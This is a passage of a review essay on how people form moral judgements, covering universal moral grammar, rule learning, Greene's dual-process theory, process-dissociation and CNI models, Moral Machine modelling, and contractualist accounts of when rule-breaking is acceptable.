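In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that these data don't divide societies into those that care about mental states and those that don't. The weight given to intention varied as much between offences as between societies. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, so "I thought it was safe" would be a poor excuse. Americans also disregard intention in some cases, such as speeding.

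Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar pattern in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings disaster on the whole community even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet they distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. They understand intention, but they treat what incest does to society as separate from whether the couple are to blame.

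A universal grammar could accommodate these findings if each society decided which offences require intention. But a theory that allowed any combination of such offences would predict very little. Mikhail would have to specify which combinations no society could have, as linguists try to do for languages.

### How a child could learn a narrow rule

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues challenge the claim that a child without innate preferences would often settle on the wrong principle. Their explanation uses the size principle, which researchers first applied to word learning. Under this principle, hypotheses that pick out fewer objects should count for more when people generalise (Peterson, 2017, *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*). Suppose a child hears someone use an unfamiliar word for three different Dalmatians. The word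 could mean "dog", but "Dalmatian" is more likely, because if it meant "dog" it would be a strange coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

The same reasoning applies to rules. If a rule can be broken in a certain number of equally likely ways, and each example of a violation is drawn at random from these, then:

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of ways to break the rule)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples. Suppose a child is trying to work out a rule about toys on the stairs. The narrow rule forbids putting toys there, and there are ten ways to break it. The wide rule also forbids leaving toys that someone else has dropped there, which adds another ten ways. The child starts out undecided and only ever sees adults scold people for putting toys on the stairs. Each example is twice as likely under the narrow rule (1/10 against 1/20).

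| Examples seen | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

Every example fits both rules, and no adult says leaving a toy is allowed. Even so, the child becomes confident in a rule that covers actions but not omissions. A similar process could explain why people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions.

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and colleagues tested this. Participants saw examples in which someone's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other actions that caused outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. The result shows that people can draw the inference, though people who already know many rules may approach a new one differently from a small child.

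The calculation also assumes that, under the wide rule, adults would scold omissions as readily as acts. If they mentioned an omission only a tenth as often as an act, perhaps because omissions are harder to notice, four examples would raise the probability of the narrow rule to only 59%. How much children can infer from not hearing omissions scolded therefore depends on what adults usually comment on.

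Participants seem to need even less evidence than the size principle alone would predict. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that a rule covered only acts. They suggest that people have learned what rules are usually like, though an innate bias could also explain the result. They call this learned expectation an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Similarly, someone who has found that several bags of marbles each contain only one colour can guess the colour of all the marbles in the next bag after drawing just one.

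If nine out of ten rules the child already knows cover only acts, one example of a toy on the stairs raises the probability of the narrow rule, which also covers only acts, to about 95%. Teaching people many rules against letting things happen should weaken the expectation that rules cover only acts if that expectation is learned, but have less effect if it is innate.

Nichols's *Rational rules* extends the approach to how people come to believe in a principle of liberty, which says that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Mikhail's grammar simply assumes such a principle.

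The distinction between means and side effects is harder to explain in this way. A rule against harming people as a means is narrower than a rule against knowingly harming them, so the size principle could favour it. But the child needs the concept of a means to consider the narrower rule at all, and the statistical calculation only selects between rules, without explaining where their concepts come from. A critic of innate moral rules can reply that children need this concept for any kind of planning, such as fetching a chair to reach a shelf, so it could be innate without being specifically moral.

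### Learning whose welfare counts

Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum model a different part of moral learning in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). In their model, a person values an outcome by its effects on her own and others' welfare, with a weight for each person. The learner infers these weights from people's actions by inverse planning. For example, suppose helping a neighbour would lower an aunt's welfare by 3 units and raise the neighbour's by 10. If she helps, her weight for the neighbour is probably at least 0.3 times her weight for herself. If she refuses a stranger the same favour, with the same effects on welfare, her weight for the stranger is probably lower.

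The weight given to each person depends on broader categories, such as relatives, members of one's group and people in general, so a few observations can guide how the learner treats someone she has never met. She then sets her own weights by moving them closer to those of people she values while keeping them consistent with her attachments. This could explain some moral change. For example, someone who grows fond of a member of a despised group may come to give everyone in that group more weight.

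The model helps explain favouritism towards relatives and group members, which Martin raises as an objection to Mikhail. The evidence for the model comes from simulations, which show that such learning is possible but not that children learn this way. The model concerns how much each person counts, and the people at risk in the Bystander and Footbridge cases are all strangers, so it would need something more to distinguish the two cases.

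### The dispute over the linguistic analogy

In a 2007 critique of universal moral grammar, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob asked whether moral competence is a separate mental system, whether it has a grammar-like structure, and whether moral differences between cultures resemble the limited options that Chomsky proposed for languages, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. They concluded that the concepts of grammar are of limited use for studying moral judgement, its development or its diversity.

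Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser replied in 2008 that the analogy is meant to guide research, and that morality need not resemble language in every respect. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it gives less support to the claim that moral rules are innate, because a comparison can suggest useful experiments even if it is wrong. Mikhail's act trees are also compatible with an explanation that is not specific to morality. Goldman developed them to describe actions of all kinds, and everyday actions such as making tea also have ends, means and side effects.

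The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Kim Sterelny dispute the claim that nobody teaches children morality. Prinz, who bases moral judgement on emotion, points out that parents punish children, withdraw affection and draw attention to a victim's distress. Sterelny emphasises that adults organise much of what children see and do, which makes moral learning easier. These observations make it plausible that children learn not to hit or steal. They explain less well how children would learn to distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, because a parent who says "look, you've hurt him" isn't explaining that distinction.

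Mikhail insists that researchers must describe what children acquire before they can decide whether children could learn it. This is a reasonable demand, and a general appeal to upbringing, such as "parents teach children right from wrong", doesn't meet it. Nichols's account is a more serious rival to Mikhail's theory because, at least for acts and omissions, it specifies the candidate rules, the evidence and the calculation.

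Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, defends a broader universal grammar with principles of justice, concern for others and respect for human beings. Respect includes not using people merely as means, and Mahlmann thinks this principle best explains the Footbridge results. He identifies these principles from considered judgements, which are dispassionate and undistorted by self-interest or factual mistakes. Like the appeal to performance errors in Ned's case, this method needs independent evidence that the judgements it excludes are distorted.

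Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, object that Awad and colleagues offered no evidence for attributing the shared ranking to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. The objection seems right, since every society has to control violence and many could have arrived at similar norms.

Jiang and Harvey also asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to throw the switch or push the man. Both groups were more willing to throw the switch, but the Chinese participants were less willing to do so than the English ones. Their answers didn't depend on whether the people at risk would die or only suffer injuries with no lasting effects. Mikhail's rules predict this, because they forbid battery as well as homicide, and five people still outweigh one. But simply counting the people harmed predicts the same result,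 so it can't show that participants were applying a rule against battery.

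## Weighing outcomes against rules in dilemmas

People who judge a sacrifice respond both to how many lives it saves and to what the agent has to do to save them. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes these responses to two kinds of mental process, which conflict in the Footbridge case but not in the Bystander case.

### Greene's theory and its evidence

According to Greene, a controlled process compares the outcomes and favours saving the five in both cases. A separate, automatic process produces the emotional response to the push but hardly reacts to the switch. Psychologists usually call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" judgement and refusing it a "deontological" one, whatever the person's reasons. Patil et al. (2021) point out that the theory treats the two processes as independent. A person may therefore accept the push because she has thought hard about the outcomes,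 or because harming people doesn't bother her much.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, reviews the main evidence. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that seems to bring emotion into decisions, refuse less often than others to sacrifice one person to save several. Volunteers refuse more often after taking a drug that raises their level of serotonin, a brain chemical involved in inhibiting actions. Both effects appear only in "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge. People also show more activity in brain regions that support controlled, attentive thinking when they make utilitarian judgements.

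If comparing outcomes takes mental effort, a distracting task should make utilitarian judgements slower or rarer. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes how Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008. Participants read each dilemma while digits scrolled across the screen, and some also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed people when they accepted a sacrifice but not when they refused one.

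Later experiments have mostly failed to support this prediction. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 1,102 people answered either under time pressure or after a delay. Those under pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the others. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the prediction. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* even reports that a demanding second task made people more willing to accept a sacrifice that required action. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but not statistically significant, and the effect for personal dilemmas alone was not significant either.

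A small effect may still exist. The distractions may have been too weak to reveal it, since most people can compare five with one while watching for digits. But if the comparison is that easy, it hardly needs a slow, effortful process. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people were less confident and found a dilemma harder when outcomes and rules conflicted, and a demanding second task didn't weaken this reaction. The researchers suggest that people have quick intuitions about both outcomes and rules. Intelligence doesn't seem to matter much either. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no association with utilitarian judgement across 675 people (r = −0.02).

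Rehren's analysis does not cover the findings on brain damage and serotonin, which still suggest that an automatic process leads people to reject personal harm. The claim that utilitarian judgement depends on effort has much weaker support.

### The value of an act and the value of its outcome

Cushman proposes that one of the two processes evaluates the act itself and the other evaluates its likely outcomes. He objects to describing them as emotion and reason because each involves both. Knowing that five is more than one motivates someone to act only if she also cares about lives, and an emotional reaction to the push requires working out that the act is a push.

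This contrast comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments which acts to choose. A "model-based" learner knows what leads to what, so it can predict the outcomes of each option and choose the best. A "model-free" learner only stores a value for each act in each type of situation, and adjusts this value after each experience:

New value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

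Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, and each push brings tears and a scolding worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value falls to −3, then −5.1, then about −6.6. The stored number contains no information about tears or scoldings. It makes pushing feel wrong even when pushing would do good. Similarly, some rats that have learned to press a lever for food keep pressing it even when they have just eaten as much as they want.

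A calculation based on outcomes gives the push and the switch the same value, but their stored values differ because pushing people has usually ended badly and flipping switches has not. A person can acquire such a value without ever having pushed someone off a bridge. Cushman cites evidence that people can also learn the values of acts by watching others or from instruction.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, gives a similar account but adds a third influence, a reflex to hold back when something bad is in prospect. She suggests that this reflex may be stronger for harm by physical contact, because people expect screams and fearful faces. Her model adds up the values from all three sources and converts the total into a probability of acting:

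P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × total))

where b sets how closely choices follow the total. The table uses invented values, measured relative to doing nothing, and b = 0.5.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | +4 | +4 |
| Learned value of the act | 0 | −6.6 |
| Reflex to hold back | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +3 | −4.6 |
| Probability of acting | 82% | 9% |

The formula could reproduce almost any pair of percentages with suitable numbers, so the account needs independent evidence about how people value acts. Cushman describes work in which he and his colleagues asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife during a play, a violent act with no harmful outcome. They also asked about seeing a footballer break his leg, a bad outcome without any act by the observer. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted refusal in moral dilemmas, even when the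 two tasks were two years apart, while aversion to the outcomes predicted it weakly or not at all.

In another experiment, participants performed pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby against a table. Their blood vessels constricted more when they performed these acts than when they watched someone else do them. This constriction is a sign of aversion. Since they expected no harm in either case, the difference must come from performing the act.

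If typical harms carry the worst values, people should judge pushing a man with one's hands more harshly than pushing him with one's buttocks. Cushman left this prediction for others to test. The footbridge experiments by Greene's group fit it poorly, because approval was almost the same for pushing by hand and pushing with a pole. But hitting people with sticks may be common enough to have acquired a bad value too.

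The negative value people learn to attach to pushing can't explain why they object to using harm as a means even when the agent only flips a switch. Cushman suggests that choosing a subgoal is an act that can itself acquire a value. An agent who needs a man's body to stop a trolley must adopt the subgoal "harm a person", and people have learned that adopting it usually ends badly. An agent who diverts the trolley onto a side track needs only the subgoal "divert the trolley".

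Crockett's explanation is that people tend to stop following a line of thought once it reaches something unpleasant. Suppose saving five is worth +5 and one death −1. A complete calculation gives +4 whether the death is a means or a side effect. When the death is a side effect, people who stop there lose only that branch and still count the +5. When it is a means, the rescue comes after it, so they never count the +5 and the act seems to achieve nothing.

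Choices outside morality could distinguish the two explanations. Stopping at unpleasant thoughts should also make people undervalue a plan that requires them to lose money before making a larger gain, whereas a learned aversion to harming people should have no effect there. Both explanations assume that people have already worked out which events are means, so they could explain Mikhail's rule but not replace his act tree.

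Learned values may also help explain why people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions. The brain's learning system appears to attach values mainly to available actions and much less to doing nothing, so people would need to think about the outcome to condemn an omission fully. Cushman cites an imaging study in which people who condemned omissions more had more activity in brain regions for controlled thinking, but found no such relationship for harmful acts.

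Greene's later work is close to this view. Greene and Young (2020) put systems that represent "the value of actions and outcomes" at the centre of moral thinking, but they still say that automatic processes often compete with controlled ones.

### Process dissociation

Ordinary trolley questions can't measure concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately, because someone who refuses the harmful act more often may care more about the rule, less about the outcome, or both. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) addresses this with process dissociation, a method from memory research. It adds dilemmas in which the harmful act also has the worse outcome, so both concerns favour refusing.

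Let U be the probability that outcomes determine a person's answer, and D the probability that the rule against harm determines it when outcomes do not. Then:

P(refuse, harm has the worse outcome) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(refuse, harm has the better outcome) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. The percentages in this example are invented.

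| | Refuses when harm has the worse outcome | Refuses when harm has the better outcome | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Anna and Ben look identical on ordinary dilemmas, where causing harm always has the better outcome. Process dissociation suggests that Anna is more sensitive than Ben to both outcomes and the rule.

Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered only U, the utilitarian tendency, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised only D, the deontological tendency, as Greene's theory predicts. But Rehren combined the 12 available process dissociation results on mental effort, from 2,577 participants, and found no significant effect. Process dissociation may separate the two tendencies well even if distraction doesn't reliably change either.

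### The CNI model

In process dissociation, refusing always means doing nothing, so someone who prefers not to get involved will receive a high D even if she has no particular objection to harm. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the CNI model to separate this preference from the influence of norms. It adds dilemmas in which a norm requires the agent to act, usually by stopping someone else from doing harm.

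The model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms determine it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I, so an I of 0.5 means no general preference between action and inaction. The table applies the four equations to a dilemma about a police officer.

| Proposed act | Norm | Better outcome | Probability of not acting |
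|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspect to find kidnapped children | Forbids the act | From acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| Torture a suspect to recover stolen paintings | Forbids the act | From not acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| Stop a partner's torture over stolen paintings | Requires the act | From acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| Stop a partner's torture over kidnapped children | Requires the act | From not acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |

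The model may explain an odd result about psychopathy. In many studies, people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers, although nobody thinks they care more about the common good. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, report these estimates from one comparison:

| Psychopathic traits | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
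| Low | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| High | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

With these values, the first equation predicts that 46% of the low group and 54% of the high group would accept harm for a better outcome. The high group would therefore look more utilitarian in an ordinary dilemma, even though its answers depend less on consequences than the low group's. It accepts more harm because norms have no measurable effect on its answers and its preference for inaction is weaker.

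The model also explains the effect of distraction differently. In two experiments, a second task raised I from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, without significantly changing C or N. If this is right, distracted people become more inclined to do nothing but don't necessarily care less about outcomes. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a single dilemma seems to account for much of the effect.

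They also question whether a preference for inaction is separate from deontology, since "first, do no harm" is a deontological principle that favours inaction. Gawronski and colleagues accept this philosophical point, but reply that the two lead to different choices when a norm requires action. Someone who follows norms will stop her partner, while someone who avoids acting won't. This seems a good reason to measure them separately, but it doesn't justify treating I as a mere bias.

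A more serious problem is that participants may disagree with the researchers about what the norms are. In one dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone approves a ransom, and the researchers assumed that a norm requires approval. Some people think a norm forbids it, because paying means giving in to kidnappers. Baron and Goodwin looked at answers that went against both the researchers' assumed norm and the better outcome. In one of the original studies, these made up 29% of answers when both favoured inaction and 32% when both favoured action.

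Baron and Goodwin then gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas and asked what each person thought about the norms and outcomes. Between 26% and 40% of answers went against both by the original researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% did by the participants' own. Some people may have adjusted their view of the norms to suit their choice, as Baron and Goodwin acknowledge when discussing the other dilemmas, but the difference is still large.

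Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes how answers change between versions of a dilemma, whether or not participants think consciously about norms. They concede that the ransom dilemma doesn't work, because changing the norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Removing this dilemma changed whether the result was statistically significant in only one of their 24 comparisons. They also argue that the model would have fitted badly if participants had not responded as though they agreed about the norms, but it fitted well in 21 of 23 published studies.

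The equations don't support that last argument. Subtracting the first from the second gives C, and so does subtracting the third from the fourth. The model has three parameters and four equations, so its main testable requirement is that consequences change answers by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires the act. If half the participants reversed the intended norms, N would shrink, but the model could still fit perfectly. N was above zero in every study except among people with high psychopathy scores, which is better evidence that participants on average responded to the norms roughly as intended.

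A group's low N remains hard to interpret. Men had a lower N than women in both studies that compared them, but Baron and Goodwin point out that men may just have answered less carefully or read the dilemmas differently. Researchers could check this by asking participants what they think each norm requires, as Baron and Goodwin did.

### Models fitted to the Moral Machine

The CNI model divides dilemmas into four kinds, which leaves out most of what can vary between them. The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, used many more kinds. Its dilemmas about self-driving cars involved twenty types of character, including girls, doctors and dogs, and varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally. People from more than two hundred countries took part. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young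 over the old.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim and colleagues give a weight to each feature of a side, such as the number of people or of children:

Value of a side = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

P(save side A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

Suppose each person has a base value of 0.5 and being a child adds another 0.8. One child has a value of 1.3 and two adults have a combined value of 1.0, so the formula predicts that the child will be saved 57% of the time.

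Each visitor answers only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate many weights accurately. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that individuals' weights vary around their group's average. The estimate for a new person starts at that average and moves away from it as her answers provide evidence that she differs. This makes good use of limited data, but someone with unusual values will at first look more typical than she is.

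In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths fitted similar models to about 15 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. Their starting model gave each type of character a value, and lowered a group's value if saving it required the car to swerve or if the group was crossing illegally. They compared this model, with its 22 adjustable parameters, to a neural network with more than 3,000. Each model learned from 80% of the data and predicted the rest. The simple model did better with small samples, but the network overtook it as the data grew, so the simple model must have been missing some regularities.

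The obvious way to find these is to look for the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. But part of each error is noise:

Average squared error = average squared gap between the model and the true pattern + noise

When a dataset contains a huge number of different dilemmas, the simple model's largest errors are often due to noise in the answers. The researchers therefore compared the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers, a method they call scientific regret minimisation. Suppose the simple model predicts that 60% of people will save a group, but nine of the ten people who saw the dilemma saved it. If the network, which has learned from many similar dilemmas, predicts 62%, the 90% is probably due to chance. If it predicts 85%, the simple model is probably missing something.

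In the largest error the researchers found, the car was heading for four people, and the alternative was to kill a dog and three cats. More than 99% of 649 participants chose to kill the people, while both models predicted that most would save them. The researchers treat this as noise, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a result from 649 people. A recording fault or an unusual group of visitors seems more likely, and neither would be a good reason to add a preference for cats to the model.

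The method works only if the network is closer to the true pattern than the data are, and nobody can check this directly. The researchers took the network's better predictions as a sign that they had enough data. The method could still miss a real effect in a rare kind of dilemma if the network hadn't learned it. The search also led to two findings about how people hold pedestrians responsible, one involving age. The researchers confirmed both findings, along with the special treatment of criminals, in new preregistered experiments.

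### What a good fit can't show

A model that accurately predicts answers it was not fitted to has captured regularities in people's choices, but several processes could produce each of its weights. The weight for swerving, for example, could reflect a rule against killing, a learned aversion to the act, a reflex to hold back or an ordinary reluctance to interfere.

This problem is particularly clear in the CNI model. The model gives consequences priority over norms, and Baron and Goodwin object that in Greene's theory the reaction based on norms comes first. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the order in the equations concerns which influence prevails, not which occurs first. They also acknowledge that all six possible orders of C, N and I fit the data equally well. Their data therefore can't show which order is correct. Reversing C and N left statistical significance unchanged in 21 of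 24 comparisons, so most of their conclusions don't depend on the order.

A weighted sum may likewise predict the choices of people who don't compute one. Someone who saves the side with more children, and compares total numbers only when the children are equal, would often choose the same side as someone who weighs both. A researcher could tell them apart by setting one child against more and more adults. The person who weighs both should eventually save the adults, while the other should keep saving the child no matter how many adults there are.

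## Judging by what people would agree to

Some everyday judgements follow neither a fixed rule nor a count of benefits and harms. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) describe a customer in a deli who drops his soup spoon and goes straight to the front of the queue for a new one. This seems acceptable, although the rule is to wait your turn. Going to the front to buy a soda doesn't seem acceptable, even if it delays the others no more than getting a spoon would.

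Contractualism, a family of moral theories that includes Rawls's, holds that whether an act is permissible depends on what the people affected would agree to. Psychologists have recently used this idea to model how people decide when they may break a rule, or what to do when no rule exists yet.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they call universalisation. The judgement depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was allowed, not on what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but dentistry isn't wrong, because most people don't want to be dentists even though they are free to.

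Universalisation makes its most distinctive predictions about threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but bad for everyone if many do. In the main experiment's scenario, twenty people are on holiday at a lake when a new hook lets them catch far more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has spoken to the other nineteen and knows that none of them will use it.

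In the first version, the others don't want more fish. In the second, they would all like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the fish stock. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second.

The model compares two imagined worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

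Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things go for the group if they all do, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. The parameter τ sets how much the difference between U(n) and U(0) matters, and β sets how readily people call an act acceptable when the two are equal.

Suppose an unchanged lake is worth 0 and a lake without fish −1. With τ = 1.4 and β = −1.15, the formula gives 76% for the first version and 44% for the second. These figures don't test the model, because τ and β are adjustable, but a second experiment allows a rough check. Everyone at the lake was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and the story varied whether heavy use would destroy the stock. John's act was acceptable to 51% of participants when heavy use would destroy the stock and to 93% when it wouldn't. If a lake that can't run out is worth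 +1, because everyone could catch more, the same parameters give 44% and 93%. The value of +1 is arbitrary, but any positive value would correctly predict more approval than the 76% in the first experiment. It is also unlikely that participants simply copied a norm from John's neighbours, because approval differed between the two versions even though the neighbours refused the hook for the same reason in both.

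In another experiment, John runs a tour boat and can raise his profits with a new motor oil that kills the fish if too many people use it. Although he would profit even if the fish died, fewer people approved of his using the oil when the fishermen also wanted it (42%) than when they didn't (71%). People were therefore considering the effect on everyone at the lake, not just on John.

However, most individuals don't appear to universalise. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant to judge John's act with six different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted it and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number passed the harm threshold, and the researchers fitted the formula to this group alone. A mixture of the three groups would give about 82% approval when few people are interested and 55% when many are, which is fairly close to the first experiment's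 results. The formula therefore seems to describe a minority, in cases chosen to reveal this kind of reasoning. The researchers had also excluded half of the 700 participants for failing questions about the story.

Children aged 4 to 11 judged similar stories, such as one about a boy who takes a stone from a path for his collection. Of the 180 who answered both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 changed in the opposite direction. The first answers alone also showed the predicted difference, with no sign that it depended on age. This is modest evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that such reasoning appears only in adults, usually after training in philosophy.

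Another explanation is that people object to free-riding. The neighbours who want the hook give something up, and John benefits from their restraint. If they don't want it, they give up nothing, and if the stock is safe, their restraint protects nothing. When asked why John's act was wrong, 86% of participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation, but 56% also accepted that it was unfair. The two explanations may be compatible, because imagining that everyone acts could be how people recognise free-riding. A story in which the others would want the hook but will never hear of it could help to tell the two explanations apart, since nobody would be holding back.

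### Imagining the deal

Virtual bargaining is a theory of how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player receives 10 and the second receives 9. If both choose B, the first receives 1 and the second receives 11. If they choose differently, they receive nothing. Both can work out that the first player would never agree to B, so both choose A.

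*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to breaking rules. In the first experiment, a rich stranger offers Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue or pouring bleach on the lawn. The offer ranges from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatens to kill Hank's son. Each of the 360 participants considered one offer and judged ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept for each kind.

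Suppose the neighbour would want $5,000 to have his house painted blue. If the stranger offers Hank $1,000, Hank and the neighbour can't make a deal. If the offer is $1 million, Hank could pay the neighbour any amount between $5,000 and $1 million and both would be better off. The model therefore predicts that Hank may break the rule if the offer comfortably exceeds what the neighbour would demand. As predicted, approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation that owners would want. Neither amount would matter under a strict rule against touching other people's property. But 59.7% of participants forbade every act they were asked about, so the rule alone could explain most people's answers.

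Counting the total benefit also predicts more approval for larger offers, so participants were also asked how much Hank would owe his neighbour if he accepted. Many chose half of the money. Others chose amounts close to the cost of the damage or, when the offer was too small to cover it, the whole offer. These are the deals we would expect two people to strike. There would be no special reason to compensate for the damage if someone were concerned only with total welfare, or to share equally if he merely cared somewhat about his neighbour.

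A second experiment tested a combination of those two motives. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger picked from the phone book. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, while nobody said he should pay only Carol. Another 41.7% said he should refuse. Only 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably do the most good.

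A simple rule that people must pay for the damage they cause would also favour Steve over Carol. The last two experiments are harder to explain this way. They described the neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or so protective of his house that he would refuse even a deal that left him better off. Across 727 people, more chose the option of accepting and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. People apparently considered what this particular neighbour would accept, which also conflicts with the idea that they imagine ideal bargainers, such as Rawls's, who don't know which person in society they will be.

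They could have done so without simulating a negotiation, by asking themselves whether he would mind. The preference for equal shares is better evidence of bargaining. But the analysis of payments in the first experiment included people who thought Hank should have refused, and some of them may have wanted to stop him profiting from a wrong. Repeating the analysis with only those who approved of the deal would show how much including the others affected the result.

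### When jumping the queue is acceptable

The property stories are deliberately strange, so people can't rely on familiar answers. Awad and colleagues used ordinary queues instead. They analysed answers from 301 people about 25 reasons for going to the front of a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable in each case. They also rated how much better or worse off it would make the person jumping the queue and various people waiting, and how much better or worse off everyone would be if all those in the same situation did it.

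The researchers also coded whether the person wanted the main service, such as buying something at the deli. This roughly captures the queue's purpose, which is to share out that service in a fair order. If only people who wanted the main service had to wait, the man with the spoon could skip the queue, but a diabetic who urgently needed sugar would have to wait. This rule also didn't explain the variation in people's answers.

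The rating about everyone in the same situation was the one most strongly related to the verdicts. Universalisation could separate the spoon from the soda. Suppose a deli serves 100 people an hour, two of whom drop their spoons and 50 of whom want another soda, and each request takes ten seconds. Letting everyone with a dropped spoon go first would delay the queue by 20 seconds an hour, while doing the same for soda would delay it by more than eight minutes.

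The correlation doesn't establish that people reason this way. The same participants gave the ratings and the verdicts, so those who disliked a request may have imagined worse consequences. Universalisation alone also doesn't easily explain the case of free tap water. Customers may want refills as often as sodas, yet the researchers expect that people usually accept going to the front for a refill. The queue's purpose might explain this, since someone asking for tap water isn't buying anything.

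The researchers' own model is a network in which facts about the situation, such as the place and the reason, affect a person's evaluations, and both the facts and the evaluations affect the verdict. Awad and colleagues report in a 2025 summary that the model predicted people's judgements better than standard machine-learning methods did.

### Cheaper ways to reach an agreement

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) combines these mechanisms in one theory, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) extends it to AI. In this theory, the ideal way to settle a moral question is for everyone affected to negotiate under good conditions. This is seldom practical, so people use methods that approximate the result with less time, information and effort. The table compares these methods.

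| Method | What a person has to work out | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Following a rule | Whether the rule covers the case | Unusual cases, such as the stranger's offer |
| Counting outcomes | The gains and losses from this act | Acts that are harmless only because few people do them |
| Universalisation | How many others would do the same, and what would follow | Cases in which one person stands to lose much more than the rest |
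| Virtual bargaining | What each person would accept | Large groups, or people whose wishes are hard to guess |

It makes sense to follow a rule in routine cases and think harder when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. But working out the bargain every time to check the rule would take up the time the rule was supposed to save. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of choosing a strategy has no straightforward solution.

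It is also unclear whether universalisation approximates a bargain. People might instead be looking for the rule that produces the most good in total, which is a utilitarian idea, and the fishing experiments can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment could do so by testing a rule that greatly benefited nineteen fishermen and ruined the twentieth, because such a rule might increase total welfare but the twentieth would never agree to it.

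### The cost of moral computation

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a formula for how much work a moral problem takes:

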